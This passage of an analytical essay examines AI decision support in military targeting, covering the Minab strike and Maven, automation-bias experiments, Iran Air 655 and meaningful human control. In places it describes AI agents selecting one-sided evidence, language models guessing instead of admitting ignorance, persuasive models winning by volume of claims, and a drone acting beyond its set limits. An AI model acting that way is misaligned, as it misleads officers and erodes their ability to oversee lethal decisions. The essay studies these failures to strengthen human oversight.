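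Reports disagree about how much AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed out-of-date information that people had compiled. According to the report that CCTV relayed, Pentagon investigators also found that some Central Command staff relied too much on AI because they expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

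Both can be right, because people could have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound without any model mistaking the school for a barracks. Suppose 5% of the entries in a database are out of date. If the software catches 80% of those and raises no false alarms, an entry with no warning has about a 1% chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for age at all, the chance is still 5%, but the screen looks the same.

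Speed makes a bad database more dangerous. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster in Minab and left less room to verify it, though AI may not have created that intelligence. If one entry in 200 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one every two days on average. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit five a day on average. The error rate is the same, but staff have far less time to learn from one mistake before they make the next.

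After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more public information to the process. These changes address the right problem, but Maven cannot correct the official databases, so a mistake that one analyst catches may still be there when the next person opens the file.

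### Language models that guess

An image model that doesn't recognize a truck may draw no box around it, but a language model that lacks the answer to a question can still write a fluent paragraph. Nothing in the prose distinguishes that paragraph from one backed by evidence.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, to measure how often this happens. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share for which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

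This guessing rate differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In an invented example, two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60% of the other 40 and gets all 24 wrong, so about 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second guesses on 5% of them and gets both wrong, so about 3% of its answers are wrong. Both models answer the same number of questions correctly, but an officer could rely on the second far more.

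Scores on a general test don't directly predict how often a model will guess when a targeting staff uses it. A model given the relevant intelligence reports may guess less often than one answering from memory, and the models on classified networks may be older versions. A military would have to measure the rate of guessing on its own kind of questions. It should include some that the files can't answer, such as who commands a unit that doesn't exist, because ordinary test questions wouldn't show whether a model invents an answer.

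Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. A language model generates "94% confident" in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may have little to do with how often the model is right. Repeating the question in different words, the precaution drawn from the simulated nuclear crises, helps only in part. A changed answer is a bad sign, but the model may also make the same mistake every time.

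### When an agent chooses the evidence

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps and decides what to look up next. Maven's users can already build agents with a Palantir tool, according to CSIS. An officer might ask an agent whether a building is a military site and get back three intelligence reports identifying it as one. The reports are genuine and the officer reads all three, but the officer doesn't know what else the agent found.

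Suppose 20 reports mention the building, and any single report on a harmless building has a 10% chance of wrongly describing it as military. If the officer had picked three reports at random, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so three reports calling the building military would be strong evidence. But if the agent searched all 20 for support, it needed only three wrong ones among them, and it could find those for about 32% of harmless buildings.

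This can happen even if the agent isn't deceptive. An instruction such as "find evidence that this is a military site" is enough, as is a search tool that ranks the closest matches to the word "military" first. Checking the three reports for accuracy doesn't help, because they exist and do describe the building that way. The independence test from earlier doesn't help much either, since the reports may come from three unrelated sources.

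The officer needs a record of the search: how many reports the agent opened, how many contradicted its conclusion and which databases it did not search. A second agent told to argue that the building is civilian would also help, especially if it used a different model and ran its own search. In Minab, a search that covered the right tool would have found the 2019 note. But both agents could miss a note in a system that neither can open. An officer with ninety seconds may also read only the first agent's summary, which raises the question of whether the officer still controls the decision.

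### What should accompany a model's output

An officer can weigh a model's output only with some information about how the model produced it. Much of this can be on file before an operation begins, so that only the details of the particular target have to be added at the time. Anything offered as evidence for a strike should come with the following:

- The exact claim, in words. "This vehicle resembles a rocket launcher" and "this vehicle is a lawful target" need different evidence.
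- The original observations behind it, with the date of each one and the date when a person last checked it. A missing date should appear as "unknown", so that nobody takes a blank for a pass.
- The share of real targets that the model finds and the share of other people or objects that it wrongly flags, from tests of the same version at the same settings.
- The estimated base rate in the area, as a range, and the chance that a flag is right at each end of it.
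- How often past outputs with the same score turned out to be right, how many cases that figure rests on, and who established the truth.
- Which of the supporting sources share data with the model or with one another.
- Any way in which the present conditions differ from the tests, such as weather, terrain or a new type of vehicle, and any decoys or other tricks the enemy is known to use.
- Every warning that the system raised about the target, with the name of anyone who overrode it and the reason. The file should also list the checks that the system does not perform.
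- For a language model, the question it was asked, the documents it was given and its answers when staff repeated the question in other words.
- For an agent, a log of what it searched, what it could not open and what it left out, with the best evidence against its conclusion placed first.

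## How people decide when a machine advises them

However well documented a model's recommendation is, it can still be wrong, and then the strike goes ahead unless the person reviewing it notices. How much the review helps depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches. If e is the model's error rate and d is the detection rate, then:

wrong strikes per recommendation = e × (1 − d)

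In the earlier list of 100 targets, where an operator removed two of the 10 wrong names, e is 10% and d is 20%. The review therefore reduces wrong strikes from 10% of recommendations to only 8%. Reducing them to 4% would require a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, or a model that makes half as many errors, provided the reviewer stays equally alert.

The formula leaves out the correct recommendations that a reviewer rejects. If a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are correct, a reviewer who rejects 5% of the correct ones lets 45 lawful targets escape, and some of them may go on to kill people.

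A detection rate therefore means little by itself. Suppose an officer rejects every fifth recommendation without looking at it. The officer will catch about 20 of the 100 wrong ones, the same detection rate as before, but will also reject about 180 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 800 strikes that go ahead, about 80 will be wrong. That is still 10%, so the officer's rejections have not made the remaining strikes more likely to be right.

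Automation bias makes people less likely to notice a machine's errors. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite good evidence that the machine does better.

### The early experiments

Much of the early research on automation bias was about aviation. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a simulated flight task. Those people did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

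People make an error of omission when they miss something because the machine raised no alert, and an error of commission when they act on its wrong advice. The military experiments described here measure only errors of commission. This is a serious gap, because if Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike, as reported, they made an error of omission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

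People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust themselves but not enough to see the pitfalls. Changing an answer can be the right decision, though, so the people who knew most about AI may have rejected more wrong suggestions or ignored more good ones.

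*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each round, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was deliberately useless. They answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

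When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. The laboratory group's first answers were right 72% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong in most of its disagreements. But the group changed their answers so often that their accuracy in those rounds fell to 54%, little better than guessing.

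Deferring to the robot's random advice was less foolish than it looks, because participants never learned which answers were right and so had no good way to find out that the advice was random. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, and it is reasonable to defer to an adviser you believe is better than you. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledged that the task did not resemble real military procedure.

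The cases where the robot agreed may be more relevant to targeting. People kept their answer about 98% of the time in those cases, and their confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot agreed and disagreed at random. An officer who has already mistaken a farm truck for a launcher is therefore unlikely to catch a model making the same mistake, and will probably feel more confident afterwards.

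### Experiments with cadets

Soldiers may not behave like the general public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 18% for the civilians. Both figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

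West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they expect to use it in combat, so their training may explain the difference. But the academy also selects its students, and the civilians took the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely known. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove training was the cause.

Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if someone changed an answer to match it, so the 8% does not imply a detection rate of 92%. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then made the same mistake, the cadet would keep the wrong answer and apparently count as having rejected wrong advice, even though in a real strike that recommendation would go through.

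The same definition makes their figures on distrust hard to interpret. They reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier trials with AI advice. But the AI was right in only about half of those trials, so that figure would mean people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. Many of them had probably already given the right answer, so they had nothing to change. The study is good evidence that cadets give in to wrong advice less often than civilians do, but much weaker evidence of how often they wrongly distrust a machine.

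The cadets also changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues took the cadets' greater response to the tested adviser as a sign of well-placed trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But in the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be right under either description. The description alone nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their answers, and a vendor's marketing could have the same effect.

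Participants in these experiments had only just met their adviser, but in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with theirs for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. After they had chosen, their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer, including 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

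Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's moral judgment, yet the group advised by the robot shifted as often as the group advised by the human. Asking officers whether they trust a system is therefore probably a poor way to learn whether it influences them.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing one's mind was not an error. The study also had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for longer. Still, many of these cadets, who were training to command, reversed a judgment about millions of deaths and then reversed it again within a single questionnaire.

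### Doctors advised by AI

The best evidence on advice from language models comes from medicine, where professionals also make uncertain judgments that can kill. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

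Physicians whose advice contained no planted errors chose the right main diagnosis in 91% of cases, compared with 76% for those who received some flawed advice. The second group's advice was flawed in three cases and sound in three, so if the whole drop came from the flawed cases, accuracy there was only about 62%. Physicians were therefore still misled by flawed advice after a 20-hour training course. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no group without it.

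The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring a detection rate. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The last column of the table applies the formula to a hypothetical targeting model that is wrong 10% of the time, using each radiologist's accuracy on the wrongly labelled mammograms as a rough detection rate.

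| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Wrong strikes per 100 recommendations if officers did equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 8.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 7.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

So it is not too pessimistic to assume that a beginner would catch only 20% of errors. Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of them, although they could see the mammogram and were not under fire. These figures can't be applied directly to officers, who do a different job and might receive wrong advice less often.

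One trial in working clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors do not seem to have copied what the chatbot wrote. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed, and the comparison does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

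### When the adviser argues its case

An image model outputs a label and a score, but a language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

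The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, and the share of claims that were wrong had almost no relation to their sense that the other side had made things up.

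The size of the effect doesn't transfer to military decisions. The models had instructions to change people's minds, the participants were paid volunteers, and the subject was political opinion. An officer trying to identify a truck can look at the imagery, and should know much more about trucks than most people know about a policy proposal. The AI's advantage was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

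The cause of the effect is more likely to carry over to military decisions. A target file with 30 claims may persuade an officer more than one with five, even if the extra 25 add nothing or are false. An agent told to find evidence that a building is military could produce such a long, one-sided file.

The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Voters may have time to reconsider, but a commander usually acts on a recommendation long before its influence fades.

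### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then a new system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate sensor data.

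While the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. A crew member picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The airliner was not transmitting that code. Operators had to move the search range by hand to follow a moving target, so the signal may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

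Shortly before the ship fired, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. Three others also thought it was descending, though perhaps not independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and less than five minutes after he learned of the possible threat.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official record contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had accurate data on the aircraft's height and speed, but misread or misreported some of it in a way that fitted the attack they expected.

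The error persisted after the emergency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

Crowe thought the errors had probably not changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending an officer of his own service, so his view deserves some caution, but he was right that the starting assumption mattered. Because the crew assumed an unknown aircraft was hostile, the captain needed evidence to hold fire, and he ran out of time to get it.

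During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, drawing partly on a British Ministry of Defence report, attribute both incidents in part to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from enemy. They add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews' organization had taught them to follow the system, so their reliance on it was not simply carelessness.

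The Patriot crews failed to catch a machine's error, which corresponds to a low d in the formula. The Vincennes disaster does not fit the formula, because people introduced the error themselves. A count of the wrong strikes that human review prevents should also include the ones it adds.

### How far the laboratory resembles the field

The experiments and the disasters both show that people who are unsure what they are looking at readily accept an identification from someone or something else, and that agreement makes them more confident whether or not it is independent. The three sailors who also thought the aircraft was descending may have made the captain more confident, roughly as the agreeing robot did with Holbrook's volunteers.

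We cannot learn from disasters how often people catch a machine's errors. Investigators write hundreds of pages when a crew shoots down an airliner, but usually nothing when a crew correctly holds fire. The 1983 Soviet false alarm is famous partly because cases in which someone caught the error seldom become public. Experiments can measure this rate, but their conditions differ from war in at least two important ways.

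Unlike an officer, the volunteers could not kill anyone, lose a ship or face a court. Someone with that responsibility might check the machine's advice more carefully, in which case the experiments would exaggerate how readily officers defer to it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might make an officer more willing to reject a doubtful strike. But on a ship that may be under attack, holding fire could kill the officer's own crew, and Crowe stressed the captain's duty to protect them. Responsibility could therefore make an officer more or less willing to fire, and experiments on volunteers with nothing at stake cannot show which.

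The other difference is how often the advice is wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of the trials in the aircraft experiments, and in 12 of the 40 cases the radiologists read after the first ten. Suppose a fielded model is wrong 1% of the time and an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day. The officer will see one error every two days on average, and will get used to clicking "approve" because the other recommendations are correct. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

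Improving a model could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, and the officer, now used to good advice, stops catching any mistakes. Wrong strikes would still fall from 8% of recommendations to 5%, so the better model is worth having. But the officer's review would no longer prevent any wrong strikes, and nobody would notice this from the falling number of mistakes.

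Most of the military experiments also differ from targeting in that participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. The Cove's commander received the recommendation first and had no earlier judgment to defend. Real officers are therefore probably more likely to go along with a machine than the experiments suggest.

### What makes people defer more or less

People defer more when a task is hard. In the nine-country study, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both hidden features and tighter time limits, so the result doesn't show how much time pressure mattered on its own. Horowitz and Kahn consider the effect of time pressure well established from other work. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence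 of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

Few of these experiments come near the workload of a wartime staff. A participant who spends ten seconds on one aircraft, with nothing else to do, has an easier job than the captain of the Vincennes or the people approving Lavender targets. The captain was directing a gun battle, manoeuvring to keep his one working gun on target, and watching a second Iranian aircraft while he decided about the airliner. Abraham's sources described approving some Lavender targets in about 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

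Experience in the task gives some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, reported an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias in more advanced residents compared with less advanced ones. At that ratio, if half of the less advanced residents followed a wrong estimate, only about 8% of the more advanced ones would. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller, but the direction matches the radiologists' results and the other medical research.

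General knowledge of AI seems to help less reliably. In the nine-country study, people with moderate knowledge of AI switched most, and the physicians in Pakistan were vulnerable after their course. An officer who has spent years looking at rocket launchers may therefore check a launcher-recognition model better than one who understands neural networks, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

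The machine's appearance matters little, so presenting its advice as plain text does not keep people from deferring to it. In Holbrook's online experiment, people reversed their answers 68% of the time for an expressive humanoid and 65% of the time for a machine that only displayed text.

People also defer more to advice that is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. This is worrying for targeting because an officer can hardly check some of Maven's outputs. The review also reports that having software explain its advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

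The same review describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made their decisions worse than they were with no advice. If reviewers were told to trust the machine less and became equally suspicious of all its advice, they would lose some of that benefit along with the harm, as would an officer who rejects every fifth recommendation out of boredom. To tell which recommendations are wrong, reviewers need time, relevant experience and evidence that did not come from the model.

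## Judging whether a person who relies on model evidence is still in control

The commander in The Cove's ninety-second case asked two questions, then approved a strike on one of seven targets. That approval alone doesn't show whether the commander was in control of the strike. Diplomats and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" since 2013 without agreeing on how to recognize it, so a lawyer or auditor judging such a case needs more precise criteria.

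### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts two conditions for responsibility from the philosophy of free will and applies them to decisions that people and machines make together. The philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. People can cause something without being responsible for it, as when a driver crashes because someone drugged their tea.

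Their tracking condition requires the people, software and screens, taken together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A correct result is not enough. In one of their examples, a viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title on television, switches it off and concludes that he won. He did win, but rain had interrupted the match and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, so the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

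A strike can also be right by luck. Whether a strike on the truck under the trees was lucky depends on whether it would have stopped if the truck had belonged to a farmer. In another of their examples, an image model told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. Similarly, a model that had learned to recognize desert sand instead of launchers could be right about every launcher in the desert and still fail the tracking condition.

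The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that a model confuses launchers with farm machinery but assume that commanders will catch the mistakes. The commanders accept responsibility but think the model is better than it is. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the system is outside human control.

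A person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is to blame for having started to drink. A pilot whose automated cockpit leaves no way to avoid a collision may be at fault for not checking the cockpit, or having it checked, before take-off. Similarly, a commander with ninety seconds to decide cannot investigate a model, so someone must have investigated it beforehand, and its designers must have made that possible.

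These conditions don't require a human decision just before each attack. Meeting them also doesn't make an attack lawful, because a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against civilians is fully in control and guilty of a crime. The main difficulty is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the same strike meets them.

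### Knowledge, time and the power to refuse

Practical criteria are easier to check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that people can apply the law only if they have the necessary training, information, time and procedures. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that most definitions of control share: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework for holding people accountable.

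For someone approving a strike, the most important conditions for control are knowledge, time and the power to refuse. The approver needs to know enough to notice if the target is wrong, and needs time to look. Human Rights Watch adds that an armed force cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. A headquarters that sets a daily quota of targets chooses how long its officers can spend on each, unlike a ship's crew that has only 40 seconds to respond to eight missiles.

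On paper, every approver can refuse, so it is easy to overlook when one can't in practice. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites an Israeli source who told reporters that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The paper also points out that officers who override a system will be blamed if they turn out to be wrong, whereas officers who follow it can blame the system. An auditor should therefore find out what happened to the last few people who refused.

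### When an agent chose the target and the evidence

An AI agent can decide which sensors to use, which reports to trust and when it has enough evidence. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that if agents built on language models do this work, a person's final approval is little more than "window-dressing".

She imagines a commander who says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, and names the most likely truck. It has also decided which data to compare and whether to ask a person for help. Engineers can write a rule about when the agent must ask, but if a language model interprets that rule, they have not really fixed when the agent will ask.

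The agent's memory makes its recommendations harder to check. After a case in which a tree's shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour, the agent might accept lower confidence the next time. Two cases that look identical to an officer could then produce different recommendations, and the officer could not tell whether the agent had used relevant experience or made a mistake.

Davidovic proposes, as a modest minimum for human control, that a person's judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why a target was hit. She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the main explanation for the mistake is what the police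 officer left out.

Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercise when they build and test an agent is not enough, because an agent that keeps revising its plan can end up too far from anything its developers or commander intended. She also does not think people can supervise it in real time, because it processes too much data too quickly. They would need another AI system to watch it, and would then be judging whether the second system worked rather than whether the target was lawful.

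The prosecutor example is persuasive, but it depends on her being unable to see the whole file. If she could have opened it and had time to, her failure to look would be a large part of the explanation. The same is true of an officer who can search the reports an agent left out. Approval also isn't always automatic. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system and tended to resist its advice, especially when many civilians could be harmed. Their resistance doesn't show that they could spot the system's errors.

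Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest when the approver sees only what the agent selected. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting them. She recommends instead that governments stop relying on human approval where it cannot work, test more, and build in some limits that no language model interprets. She also wants them to decide how far a human judgment may be from the outcome and still count.

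### Extending control to decision support

Amoroso and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar worries. They would keep the demand for human control over autonomous weapons and extend it to software that advises people. Under their standard, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's picture of the situation is accurate, consider its recommendation properly, judge the likely effects of acting on it, and reject anything they disagree with.

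Amoroso and colleagues argue mainly that people can act as a fail-safe. Researchers have found images that fool AI models but would not fool a person, so a human reviewer can sometimes catch an error that a second, similar model would repeat. In decision support, a person always makes the final decision, but Amoroso and colleagues say this protects against errors only if the person has a real chance to find them.

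The Israeli case is their main example of people losing that chance. A source in the targeting division said that output had risen "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", which is about 730 times as many. The source compared the work to a factory and said there was no time to examine a target in depth. The Israeli military disputes reports that its analysts did not examine targets properly. The officers were short of time because of the pace their superiors had set, not because anyone was about to attack them.

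Leaders have little time to respond to a nuclear warning, and supporters of AI hope that faster processing will give them longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because somebody has to check the warning. If a model detected a launch three minutes sooner but officers needed four minutes to verify its answer, the leader would have one minute less than before.

It goes too far to argue from the reported 10% error rate that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking unlawful targets, and so broke the law. An armed force whose analysts were wrong only once in 1,000 strikes would also be virtually certain to make mistakes over a long war. A better legal question is whether officers could feasibly have caught more of the errors. If they had only 20 seconds because of a quota, the answer is probably yes.

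Extended control also slows military action. Amoroso and colleagues largely accept this because they want armed forces to resist the race for speed. A commander who fears an enemy will strike first may not accept the delay. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty, but given the state of world politics, they suggest countries might have to start by changing their own military manuals.

### Command over purposes and limits

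Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong aim for machines that can act by themselves. A machine that needs constant supervision may fail when an enemy jams its radio link, and requiring approval for each step would give up most of the speed that autonomy offers. They instead propose "meaningful human command", based on mission command, which dates back to the Prussian army. A commander sets a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

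In one example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, with instructions to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way around it would add 7%. The vehicle requests permission, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour only when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves it.

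This is a reasonable way to save a life, but it would be dangerous in a strike. Suppose the commander had limited a drone to attacking radars inside a valley, and the drone found a radar 200 metres outside it while its link was down. If the drone attacked because that seemed to serve the mission, later approval would not undo any deaths. When force is irreversible, a machine that reaches a limit and cannot get an answer has to stop.

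Purposes are also harder to give a machine than limits. An engineer can test whether a drone stays inside a valley for two hours. But an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", an example from Davidovic, has to work out the smaller goals itself and change them as the situation develops. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, but they answer that designers can shape the machine's choices and that commanders can train with it until they know its limitations.

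They also want to secure accountability through the military unit as a whole, using its established rules and norms. This conflicts with the tracing condition, which requires an individual who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, because a unit can have excellent procedures without including such a person.

The two approaches are closer on other points. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for control do not require micromanaging a machine, which is what Hepworth and colleagues object to. An order to attack "any radar in this valley for the next two hours" could meet those conditions if the weapon reliably kept to it and the commander knew what else in the valley might look like a radar.

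### Relying on evidence that other people selected

Few commanders have examined all the evidence for a strike themselves. They rely on pilots, interpreters, informants and analysts, each of whom leaves things out. If that has always been acceptable, it is hard to see why a commander should lose control just because software does some of the selecting. Davidovic's own example supports this objection, since a police officer, not software, hid the alibi.

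An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary website, argues that AI gathers and processes information faster and better without changing the standards for a lawful target. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* says that analysts still verify the intelligence and legal teams review it.

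Software can improve the evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for places on the global No Strike List, which records civilian facilities such as hospitals. The tool can repeat the search several times before a strike, whereas a tired analyst might check once. The list can be out of date, but checking it consistently is still an improvement.

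However, standards can change. The Israeli army, for example, reportedly changed its definition of a Hamas operative. Software can also affect how officers classify people even when its output does not state anyone's legal status, as the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* points out. A score of 0.9 for "unusual movements" does not identify a man as a fighter, but it may lead an officer to start seeing him as one.

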